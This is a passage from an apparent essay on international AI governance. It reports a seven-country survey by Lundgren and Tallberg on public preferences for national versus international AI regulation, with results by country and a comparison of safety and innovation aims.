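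Those inspectors worked for the two governments, not an independent authority, and the treaty came only after a change of leadership in Moscow. Sixteen years is also a very long time in AI, because developers expect machines to take over much of their research soon.

### What citizens prefer

Governments sometimes refuse an international authority because voters wouldn't accept it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, gives the best evidence of whether this is true for AI. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

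As in the Costa Rican survey of companies, each person chose between pairs of proposals, this time for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where people's views follow their country's competitive position. A person in a leading country may see a common rule as a limit on an advantage, while someone in Brazil may see it as the only way to influence foreign developers.

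| Country | Preferred level of AI regulation |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, United Kingdom | International |
| China | National |
| United States | No clear preference |

Survey respondents who supported working with other countries on global problems, even at some cost to national sovereignty, also had a stronger preference for international AI rules. This fits the idea that an international outlook makes people more willing to accept shared authority. But the survey didn't measure where that outlook came from, so it can't show whether foreign colleagues or customers contributed to it. People with high incomes, good education and professional jobs, who probably have more ties abroad than most, were no more supportive of international rules than other respondents.

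Most people also cared little whether regulation was national or international. Across all seven countries, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as the one between international and national proposals. A government that passed a strict national safety law would therefore give most people much of what they wanted. Support for international rules was stronger for military AI, but the Council of Europe's AI treaty does not cover defence.

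The survey suggests that US public opinion is not the reason Washington's limit is so low. A president who wanted an international agreement would have to persuade many Americans, but would not start with most of them opposed. Chinese opinion is closer to Beijing's position, though Chinese respondents may have been guarded in their answers. Their government also needs no popular vote to ratify a treaty.

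None of the proposals mentioned foreign inspectors or the power to stop a company's project. Americans who have no preference between national and international rules might well come to prefer national ones if the international rules involved inspections by Chinese officials.
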